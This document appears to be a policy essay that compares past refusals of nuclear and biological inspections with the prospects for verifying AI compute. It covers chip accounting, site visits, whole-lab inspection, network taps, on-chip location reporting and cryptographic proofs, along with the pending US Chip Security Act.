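North Korea probably refused the special inspection because it was hiding plutonium. Military secrecy does not explain the refusal well, since the agency offered to discuss ways of protecting unrelated secrets as long as inspectors could take their samples, and North Korea would not discuss a special inspection at all. Hiding plutonium is also the likely reason it unloaded its reactor in May 1994, so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history.

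North Korea may also have accepted inspectors in 1992 without realising how much they could learn from a few samples. Any right of inspection agreed before the tools exist carries the risk that the host will withdraw its consent when it discovers what the tools can do.

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze at the Yongbyon nuclear complex for eight years, but the deal postponed their visit to the waste sites, which never took place. In October 2002 the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme, and the oil deliveries soon stopped. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records that North Korea began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out five days later. It announced its withdrawal from the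 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007 under another deal, nine months after North Korea's first nuclear test. They left in April 2009 and have not returned, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024). By April 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was citing an estimate of a few dozen North Korean warheads, as Euronews (2026) reported.

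North Korea admitted inspectors when it was getting something in return, though only to plants it had already declared, and expelled them when the bargain failed. The value of its nuclear programme was not the deciding factor, or it would have been less willing to admit inspectors in 2007 than in 1993.

### Iran

Inspectors' access to Iran also depended on the deals Iran made. Iran applied the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stronger inspection rules of 1997, from December 2003 until February 2006 without ever ratifying it. In 2015 it made a deal with six powers, accepting the protocol again in return for sanctions relief. The deal also let the IAEA continuously monitor the equipment that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by then, far more than in 2003, but it accepted closer inspection than before.

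The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. A year later Iran began abandoning its commitments in stages. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the extra monitoring under the deal. In June 2022 it removed the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency will never be able to determine how many centrifuges Iran made in the meantime.

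The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) continued routine inspections in Iran under a 1974 agreement, and its inspectors were inside the underground Fordow plant on 10 June 2025. Two days later, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of that agreement for not cooperating over undeclared material and activities. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

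On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the two sides agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the board passed another resolution demanding information. According to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, Iran had in the meantime let inspectors into its undamaged facilities but not the bombed ones. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have reached only the Bushehr power plant.

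Iran wrote to the agency that February that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the threats continued. According to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran added in November that nobody could guarantee that information from inspections "would not be used for further attacks". In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States reply that the agency sees no technical or safety reason to stay away. This reply misses Iran's point, because inspectors could be safe at a site and still report where the uranium is, and one of the governments that would read their report has bombed Iran twice.

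Fear of attack cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Iran cut access in 2021 and had left the agency's questions unanswered since 2019. Iran also gains bargaining power if nobody knows where its uranium is. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a bomb. The agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its measure for one weapon, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further.

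In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency still could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency asked for "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return. The agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September.

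Iran's 1974 inspection agreement is still in force, and the agency insists that Iran cannot suspend it. This early right to inspect gives other governments a legal basis for calling Iran's refusal a violation, but it has not got inspectors into the bombed plants.

### New START

Russia stopped admitting American inspectors even though the weapons they examined had hardly changed. New START, signed in 2010, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each 18 inspections a year. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections before halting them in March 2020 because of Covid-19.

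The United States wanted to resume inspections under the New START treaty in 2022. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and in August it announced that its bases were temporarily exempt from inspection. It said Western sanctions, visa rules and flight bans kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States, which American officials denied. On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and then asking to inspect them.

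Russia said it would keep to New START's limits on warheads but withheld data, and the United States responded by withholding its own. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended, but the offer did not include inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no inspection arrangement replaced it.

The main cause was clearly the collapse in relations, which also contributed to Russia's departure from Open Skies. American inspectors had been visiting Soviet and then Russian missile bases, with some gaps, since 1988. The visits survived the end of the Soviet Union, when the two governments were becoming friendlier, but not the war in Ukraine. Hostility had made the same visits more dangerous to the host. Putin's complaint resembles Iran's, since both governments feared that inspectors would help an enemy choose targets.

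### Brazil and India

Brazil's dispute with the IAEA is a better test of whether valuable technology makes states resist inspection, because Brazil was at peace and on fairly good terms with the agency. In early 2004, Brazil refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges at Resende, an enrichment plant it was building near Rio de Janeiro. The inspectors wanted a full view of the hall, but Brazil had put panels about two metres high around the centrifuges.

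Brazil said its centrifuges had unusual magnetic bearings that gave it a commercial advantage. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that Brazil worried it would have only two hours to cover the secret parts before inspectors came in. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* suggests that Brazil may have wanted to hide that its design came from Urenco, a European enrichment company, through a German engineer whom the German authorities wanted for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq. That is plausible but unproven, and Brazil could have had both motives.

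There was also some reason to suspect a weapons programme. Brazil had started a secret one in 1975 and abandoned it in the late 1980s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). But nobody produced evidence that the programme had resumed, and Brazil's readiness to compromise counts against the suspicion.

In late 2004 the International Atomic Energy Agency let Brazil keep the centrifuge bearings covered in the first part of its enrichment plant, while inspectors could see the pipes leading to and from the centrifuges. Inspectors could still measure the uranium going in and coming out and test for unusually enriched particles, but they lost some ability to notice changes in the centrifuges. The 1971 model safeguards agreement had let hosts screen off secret processes in much the same way.

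Brazil has been less flexible about the Additional Protocol. In 2004 its ambassador in Washington said the government was studying such a protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections*, but Brazil still has none. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting further nuclear restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming. Brazil also regards the inspection agency it has shared with Argentina since 1991 as sufficient reassurance.

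Brazil is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, a more recent interest that may harden this position. Since 2022, it has been negotiating special inspection procedures for the submarine's fuel. In a 2026 statement, Brazil said the procedures should let the IAEA confirm that no material goes missing while protecting sensitive technology.

India makes the same complaint about unequal rules, but its records show that such complaints can reveal little about motives. It refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, objecting publicly that the treaty imposed inspection on countries without nuclear weapons while leaving the nuclear powers free to build more. Indian government papers from that April, examined in IDSA's *NPT@50*, show that officials had already decided against signing and wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. M.A. Husain, who represented India in the negotiations,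 privately thought it was hard to justify demanding disarmament in a treaty about the spread of weapons. But he advised his government to keep making the argument, and to avoid giving the impression that China's bomb was the main reason for refusing.

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and more in 1998. In 2005 the United States offered to reopen nuclear trade if India separated its civil plants from its military ones and put the civil ones under safeguards. India had 22 power reactors finished or under construction, and its 2006 plan opened 14 of them to the IAEA. The plan excluded the other eight power reactors, as well as the breeder reactors, the enrichment plants and most of the reprocessing.

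American negotiators had pressed India to open its breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons, to inspection. Anil Kakodkar, the head of India's atomic energy department, said publicly that the reactors had to stay closed to inspectors because India needed them for energy and for its nuclear deterrent. He was unusually frank that the government was refusing inspectors because the technology was valuable. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it broke no promise by refusing.

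The deal still brought far more of India's nuclear industry under inspection, though the plants most useful for weapons remained closed to inspectors. Before the deal, inspectors had the right to inspect only six of the 14 reactors, all six built with foreign help. India accepted more inspection after it had nuclear weapons than before, because it needed foreign uranium and wanted foreign reactors.

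### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then ran a vast, secret biological weapons programme for almost two decades.

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the draft of 2001, members would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of these sites, and a member could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that redrafting could not fix it. He argued that it would not catch cheats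 and would endanger both biodefence and business secrets. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

Drug and biotechnology companies had lobbied hard over the visits. PhRMA, the main association of American drug makers, would accept investigations of specific suspicions but opposed routine visits to firms not under suspicion. Companies feared that a visitor who recognised a strain or a piece of equipment might work out how they made a product, and that rumours of germ weapons could ruin their reputations. American negotiators had already weakened the draft, partly to meet these concerns, which made it easier for their own government to call it ineffective.

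Biodefence secrecy probably mattered at least as much. In September 2001 journalists revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment and planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. Officials said all of this work was defensive. Inspectors might have disagreed, and even inspectors who agreed would have learned which threats American defences could not yet stop.

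The technical objection was serious. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing it, but bacteria multiply, so measuring stocks won't reveal the theft of a vial, which can seed a large batch within weeks. The same tanks can make vaccines or weapons, and staff can clean them quickly. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* gives similar reasons for governments' continuing reluctance to open their laboratories.

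Such uncertainty can undermine inspections. Suppose, for example, that two of 2,000 laboratories are working on weapons, and that inspectors correctly suspect a guilty laboratory 60% of the time but wrongly suspect an innocent one 3% of the time. If they visited every laboratory, they would suspect about 61, of which only one or two would be guilty. Inspectors could clear the others by investigating further, but each investigation would expose more secrets.

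Supporters of the protocol replied that visits did not have to prove guilt to be useful, because a cheat would have to keep up a convincing cover story for years. The inspections in Iraq gave some support to this view. United Nations inspectors found that the Iraqi government could not account for many tonnes of the nutrient used to grow bacteria, and in July 1995 it admitted producing germ-warfare agents in bulk. But those inspectors had much stronger powers than the protocol would have granted.

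The convention's members set up a working group on strengthening it in 2022. By its seventh session, in December 2025, the group had produced only draft reports, which recommended creating another group to discuss compliance and verification. The members had four meetings scheduled for 2026. In September 2025 President Trump proposed an AI system to verify the convention, but, as the Georgetown Security Studies Review points out, software cannot create a right to inspect that the members have not agreed to. The system would also have little data to analyze, because 74 of the 113 countries that submitted the convention's voluntary annual reports kept them restricted.

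This case gives the timing argument some support, because modern biotechnology barely existed as an industry in 1972 and an inspection clause would have met less commercial opposition. But no such clause was on offer. The Soviet Union had resisted inspectors on its soil for decades, and Western governments accepted a ban without them partly because they saw little military use for germ weapons. Chemical companies also had valuable secrets to protect, yet their main associations supported inspections after years of trial visits. The value of the biotechnology industry was therefore only part of the problem in 2001. Inspectors also had no method for germs that worked as well as their method for chemicals.

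### How much the technology's value explains

| Refusal or limit | Most likely main cause | Part played by growing value |
|---|---|---|
| **North Korea, 1993** | Hidden plutonium | Small |
| **United States, biological protocol, 2001** | Biodefence and commercial secrets, weak methods | Large |
| **Brazil, 2004** | Secrets about the centrifuges, resentment of unequal rules | Moderate |
| **India, 2006** | Protection of its weapons programme | Large |
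| **Iran, 2021–2026** | A failed bargain, then war, perhaps concealment | Small |
| **Russia, 2022–2023** | War in Ukraine | None |

The technology's value mattered most when governments were deciding whether to accept a new kind of access. The United States had never agreed to inspections of its biodefence laboratories, nor India to inspections of its breeders. Brazil had accepted safeguards but disputed how much they let inspectors see. North Korea, Iran and Russia withdrew access they had already given, and each had a stronger reason than the technology's rising value. This pattern slightly supports the timing argument, because it suggests that value alone seldom leads a government to expel inspectors. It also suggests that early consent gives little protection against cheating, broken bargains and war.

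Six cases are too few to prove this, and they are not a fair sample, because disputes make the news more often than routine monthly inspections. During the dispute over Resende, the IAEA was inspecting ten other centrifuge plants and 897 nuclear sites of other kinds, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). Some of those centrifuge plants belonged to companies with more valuable secrets than Brazil's. In the early 1980s, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Australia and the United States had worked out with the inspectorates how to admit inspectors to centrifuge halls at short notice. Their compliance is strong evidence that advanced technology and inspection can coexist.

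The record also omits states that would refuse inspection but have never been asked. The IAEA does not ask to inspect American, Russian or Chinese warhead factories, so those governments never have to refuse. A list of disputes therefore exaggerates resistance among countries that have accepted inspection and understates it among the most powerful ones.

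## What can be inspected in AI now, and what needs new technology

Inspectors could count chips, visit datacentres and read company records today if governments let them in. But nobody can yet check what a rival's chips are computing without also seeing the rival's secrets. The premise for winning inspection rights early, that the tools for using them do not exist yet, is therefore only partly true for AI.

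Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 hardware methods that appear in policy proposals. Most of those in use today monitor or restrict chips, such as cloud companies' billing records and export controls. Of the six methods for verifying a developer's claims, Ansari considers only physical inspection fully usable now. (The ratings come from published descriptions, not from tests.)

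The main methods fall roughly into this order of readiness:

| Method | Claim it can check | What it exposes | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip records** | How many chips exist and who has them | Sales and customers | Records exist, but no shared register |
| **Satellites and power data** | Whether a large site exists, and its rough size | Little that rivals can't already see | Usable for large sites |
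| **Visits** | Whether the hardware matches a declaration | Size, layout and suppliers | Usable now |
| **Company records and interviews** | What staff trained, and how | Code, methods and plans | Usable now |
| **Network taps and power meters** | Whether declared jobs explain the chips' activity | Very little, if the design works | Parts exist, but no complete system |
| **On-chip reporting** | Where a chip is, and later how much it computes | Location, perhaps usage | Location soon, metering in years |
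| **Cryptographic proof** | Whether a declared computation followed a rule | Almost nothing | Slow, and shown on small models |

### Counting the chips

To find out how many AI chips a country has, inspectors would start at the factories. Fewer than two dozen plants made the most advanced kinds of chip in 2023, according to Ansari. Inspectors could use sales records to follow each numbered chip from the plant to a datacentre and eventually to the scrapheap. Few companies would have to cooperate, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret datacentres, partly because developers are getting better at splitting one training run among many sites.

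Suppose inspectors tried to account for every AI chip sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips sold by then had the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, and that about 16 million of these H100 equivalents were running. The other entries in this account are invented:

| Entry | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Sold, by the makers' records | 20,000,000 |
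| Declared as running in datacentres | − 16,000,000 |
| Declared as in transit, in storage or being installed | − 3,700,000 |
| Declared as broken or scrapped | − 100,000 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **200,000** |

The gap is 1% of the total. Whether that matters depends on how many chips a large training run needs, which is

N = C / (s × u × t)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, s is a chip's rated speed, u is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second when it works with 8-bit numbers. If the chips reach 40% of that speed and the run lasts 90 days, the results are:

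| Training run | Operations | H100 equivalents needed | Share of all chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 81,000 | 0.4% |
| A leading model of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 211,000 | 1.1% |

The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI, which calls it the largest known run. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* is the source for the 2026 model, and is a less certain estimate. The missing 200,000 chips could therefore carry out two runs the size of Grok 4's at once, or almost one for a leading model of 2026. A cheater willing to wait would need fewer. In a year, 20,000 chips could match Grok 4's training, so even an error of 0.1% would matter. (The formula may be slightly generous to the cheater. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an expert who thinks 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 chips, against 162,000 here.)

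Public figures are much less accurate than this. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The number of chips awaiting installation is also uncertain. If installation takes six months instead of three, only 12 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the difference between the two estimates is 20 times the gap the inspectors are looking for. Inspectors would need the chips' serial numbers and the makers' confidential records. With those, the count could be much more exact than nuclear accounting, because chips can be counted individually and don't leave residue in pipes as plutonium does.

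Chips already sold are harder to register. The world's stock tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling and inspectors could never trace the older chips, a register begun at the end of 2025 would miss a third of the stock after one year, a ninth after two and slightly over 1% after four. Even if governments' willingness never changes, there is reason to start early, because each year of delay adds many chips that someone will have to find later.

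### Satellites, power use and visits

A large hidden cluster would need a lot of electricity. OpenAI's datacentres drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and held around 1.7 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that rate the 200,000 missing chips would draw about 220 megawatts, as much as some 170,000 American homes, which would be hard to hide in one building. Outside analysts can already make rough estimates of foreign sites. A report from November 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, estimates that Huawei's datacentre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

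Smaller sites are harder to detect from their power use. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, or a steady 150 kilowatts, too little to stand out anywhere. Power readings also can't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often these readings would raise false alarms, and researchers would have to measure that before anyone based an accusation on them. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will soon be able to spread training over many small datacentres with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors will have to cover small sites too.

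Site visits need no new equipment, but there are not yet trained inspectors or an agreement to admit them. MIRI suggests modelling the visits on the START missile inspections, with inspectors counting the chips and checking for tampering. They would learn a lot about the hardware but nothing about what it had computed before they arrived.

Scher and Thiergart propose limiting what chips can do through wiring that inspectors could check on visits. A datacentre would connect its chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The chips could still answer users in text but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to read any code. Ansari is more doubtful, because newer training methods need far less communication between chips. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters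 (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method can produce models that match the leading ones.

### Company records and whole-lab inspection

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer used, for how long and with how much network traffic, for billing. Software can use these records to recognise AI training. Ansari cites a classifier that was right 95% of the time across ten model designs, but nobody in that test was trying to fool it, and nobody has systematically tested such software against people who are.

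Interviews and protected whistleblowing are also ready. Baker and colleagues count them among six largely independent "layers" of verification, along with intelligence work, security features in chips, network taps, and external sensors such as power meters. How well interviews and whistleblowing would work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. Such methods can be set up quickly, but Harack and colleagues would not have an agreement rely on them alone.

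In an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety propose that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's AI companies, which they call "whole-lab inspection". The inspectors would have read-only access to a company's logs and other files, which they could search with AI agents, and they could question staff. To enforce a ban on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, for instance, they would start with the computing jobs using the most chips and find out what each was for. Chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data would help them look for hidden projects. Choussat and Khoja say that none of this requires new inventions, and that it could hold development back for years while engineers built something better.

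The logs exist and people can read them, but the inspectors would depend on monitoring systems run by the company they were inspecting. That may be good enough when a government inspects a company in its own country, where it can use the courts and the police. When rival states inspect each other, a government and its companies might cooperate to deceive the inspectors, so the inspectors would have to establish that the logs were complete. The unfinished devices are mostly meant to solve that problem.

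Read-only access prevents inspectors from changing the code, but it would still create an enormous risk of theft, because a thief only needs to read the code. The files contain the training methods a rival would most like to have, and probably also show where the company's security is weak. The warhead inspectors whom Choussat and Khoja cite as a precedent did not get to read the designs, so their work is a better model for counting chips than for reading code.

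Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets leak anyway, and that if one country raced ahead, its rival would soon catch up by stealing from it. This is a reasonable point, but inspectors would still learn more than spies. They would get everything, continuously and by right, while spies get fragments, often late, and the company can try to stop them. If espionage revealed that much, each government would already know whether the other was breaking a slowdown and would need inspectors less. The reply is more convincing once a slowdown is in force, since a stolen training method is less useful to a country that has promised not to use it. Even then, a company would be handing its methods to the home country of its competitors.

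### Network taps and a sealed room

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from 2026, describes how inspectors might check computations without reading them. The equipment would fit onto existing datacentres:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. They turn each piece into a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the data but would change if the data did.
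2. The inspecting state receives only the fingerprints, and the host keeps the data.
3. Later, inspectors pick fingerprints at random. The host must put the matching data into a sealed room inside its own datacentre.
4. At least three computers in the room repeat the computation and check it against the agreed rules. The host trusts one of them, the inspecting state another and a third party the third.
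5. If the computers agree, a minimal verdict leaves the room, over a link that both sides can watch.

Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking records at random. If a fraction p of the records is false, n checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming that checking a false record always reveals it to be false. With p at 0.1%, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance, whether the datacentre handled a million jobs or a billion.

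Cankaya avoids any chip that both sides would have to trust, because such electronics have proved hard to build in arms control. Nuclear laboratories spent three decades trying to make electronics that rivals could both trust for inspecting warheads, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In Cankaya's design, each state trusts its own computer, and both sides need to examine only simple parts such as optical splitters, which are little more than glass fibres fused together.

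The goal, not yet met, is for the equipment to cost under 1% of the hardware it monitors and take weeks or months to install. Some parts work in early form. Cankaya has repeated a small language model's computation exactly, down to the rounding errors, so an honest rerun can match the original. Amodo, the hardware firm, has run first experiments on wiping a machine's memory in a way outsiders can check. But the high-speed links that chips use in training carry much more data than the links to users, and engineers do not yet know whether the high-speed links can be tapped cheaply. Nobody has built the tamper-resistant filter that would strip hidden signals out of the traffic. The design also assumes guards and cameras around the equipment at all times.

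Governments would have to agree on what to do when a check fails, because a faulty cable and an attempt to cheat can look alike. The agreement would soon collapse if they treated every failed check as a violation, but it would deter nobody from cheating if they excused them all.

Power meters could support or partly replace the taps. In Baker and colleagues' version, sensors estimate how much computing a cluster has done, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared jobs. The computing used by the declared jobs must then add up to the estimated total. Researchers still need better models of how much power each kind of job should use, and tests that can recognise data made up to pass inspection. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could catch a state that cheats, but think the readings might work if inspectors could briefly see the code to calibrate them.

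### Chips that report on themselves

The simplest on-chip function reports a chip's location, based on how long the chip takes to reply to a server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the location to a region, which reveals little about the owner. Researchers cited by Ansari think a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 chip already has security features that could support such a system. Governments are arguing about whether to require chips to report their location.

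A state that has the chip may be able to tamper with it and falsify the answers, and MIRI says current chips are not secure enough to prevent this. Their security may still be good enough to catch an ordinary smuggler.

Metering, in which a chip counts its own operations, is much further off. Existing chips have counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Useful coverage would therefore arrive five and a half to eight years after serious work begins.

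Trust may be a harder problem than engineering. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A Chinese buyer could not be sure that an American chip reported only what the two governments had agreed, and an American inspector could not rule out that a Chinese chip left something out. Buyers have even more reason to resist chips that an outside authority could slow down or switch off, as some proposals would allow.

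### Proof of what a chip computed

Some AI chips already offer "confidential computing", which runs a program in a protected part of the chip and produces a signed statement of what ran. A developer might use it to show that a model passed an agreed safety test without handing over the model. Ansari reports that current versions do not work across several chips at once, while the largest training runs use many thousands. The technology was also designed to protect cloud customers from one another, and is less reliable against an owner who can open the machine.

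Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of secure hardware. They let a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's parameters. Producing a proof takes much longer than running the model. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text), a calculation the same chip could do in well under a second.

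Inspectors need only a sample, which makes this more practical than it sounds. At 803 seconds each, 3,000 proofs would take 100 such chips about seven hours. However, the leading models are far larger, and researchers still have to make the proofs handle the rounding errors of real AI chips. Proving how a developer trained a model is even harder. In one approach, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training so that inspectors can repeat a few of the steps in between, but inspectors would need a computer that both sides trust.

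Even a perfect proof covers only the computation the developer declares, so inspectors would still have to count the chips and guard the cables. New technology would reduce what inspectors see in a datacentre, but they would still need to be let in. This supports negotiating access early, because the same basic right would be useful with both today's methods and better ones.

### How long the missing parts would take

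The main assessments differ less than they appear to, because they rest on different assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that developers can spread training over many sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might cover even that work. Under these assumptions, they judge that rules on datacentre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They expect verification for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. They think engineers could build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, but that new functions inside the chips would take several years.

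Baker and colleagues, who drew on 18 expert interviews, are about as optimistic in the long run. They found a plausible way to overcome every obstacle they identified, and think that any one of their six layers, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. But they expect states to be able to evade the technical layers until much more research and testing is done. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that one device for monitoring chips could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing hardware. Two years later, Cankaya's draft still lists essential parts that nobody has made. This doesn't refute the estimate, which assumed substantial political will, but it does show that the technology won't be developed without a deliberate effort.

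These assessments are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate studies would be. Scher is also an author of the report by Harack and colleagues, Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues, and Cankaya thanks Scher and Baker for comments. The assessments are also of designs, and the test that matters, an attack by a rival state on a working system, has not happened yet.

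Ansari adds that governments can impose functions on AI chips only while a few companies in a few countries make the chips. China is investing heavily to end its dependence on those companies, and developing the most useful devices would take about as long as this opportunity may last. This reason for hurrying is separate from the timing argument because it concerns leverage over chip makers, and it would hold even if governments became more willing to accept inspection. It applies less to an agreement that China joined voluntarily, because China could then require the same functions from its own chip makers.

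### Why AI is not like plutonium

Comparisons with the IAEA work fairly well for chips but badly for models. Taking plutonium from a store leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but copying a model doesn't, because the original is still there. Inspectors who find a forbidden model can't be sure they have found every copy, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. They would therefore have to catch a violation during training, or accept that they may never undo it.

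Nuclear inspectors can also look for traces of past activity, because uranium dust clings to walls for years. A computation leaves only records, which its owner can delete, so Cankaya wants to collect fingerprints while the chips are running.

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, so the IAEA can use a fixed figure for decades, but the computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. If it halved every year, for example, a developer could match Grok 4 after three years with about 10,000 H100s running for 90 days, or 0.05% of all the chips sold by 2025. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or improve a finished model with further training that typically uses less than 1% of the original computing. Using more computing while a model answers questions can also make it more capable, and limits on training don't cover that.

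The European Union's AI Act shows how quickly a computing threshold can become outdated. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Grok 4's took 50 times as many. Ansari cites critics who call the threshold obsolete because developers can now build strong models with much less computing. An agreement that wrote such a threshold into its text would need frequent renegotiation. An agreement would last longer if it gave inspectors access to large clusters and let a technical committee set the threshold. But as training became more efficient, the committee would have to send inspectors to smaller and smaller sites, whose owners had never expected to be inspected.

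## Chip tracking, datacentre visits and access to AI companies

No rival governments have yet inspected each other's AI development. Existing permissions are narrower. The United States attaches conditions to its chip exports, a few governments can demand information from domestic companies, and some companies invite outside testers. Most of these arrangements date from 2023 or later, and several have lapsed.

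### Location checks on exported chips

The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, so smugglers buy them through companies in other countries. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks to show where exported chips end up. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In July the bill was heading into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Negotiators were still working on the text in mid-November, so location checks were not yet legally required.

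The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose among about four kinds, including on-chip reporting and periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, so the bill would not necessarily make chips signal where they are. A company's own statement might also count, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The law could therefore lead to auditors in hundreds of foreign datacentres, or only to signed statements from companies.

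Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a cheat who knows the date could move incriminating objects beforehand. Advance notice is a serious problem when inspectors are looking for hidden objects, but it matters less when they are checking for missing chips, because a smuggler would have to get the chips back from China or replace them with fakes. Suppose a site should hold 10,000 chips, but its owner has sold 300 and put dead ones in their place. Auditors who switched on 100 chips chosen at random would find at least one dead chip about 95% of the time, even if the owner had known the date for months.

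Chip makers dispute whether the stricter options would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about Foster's account.

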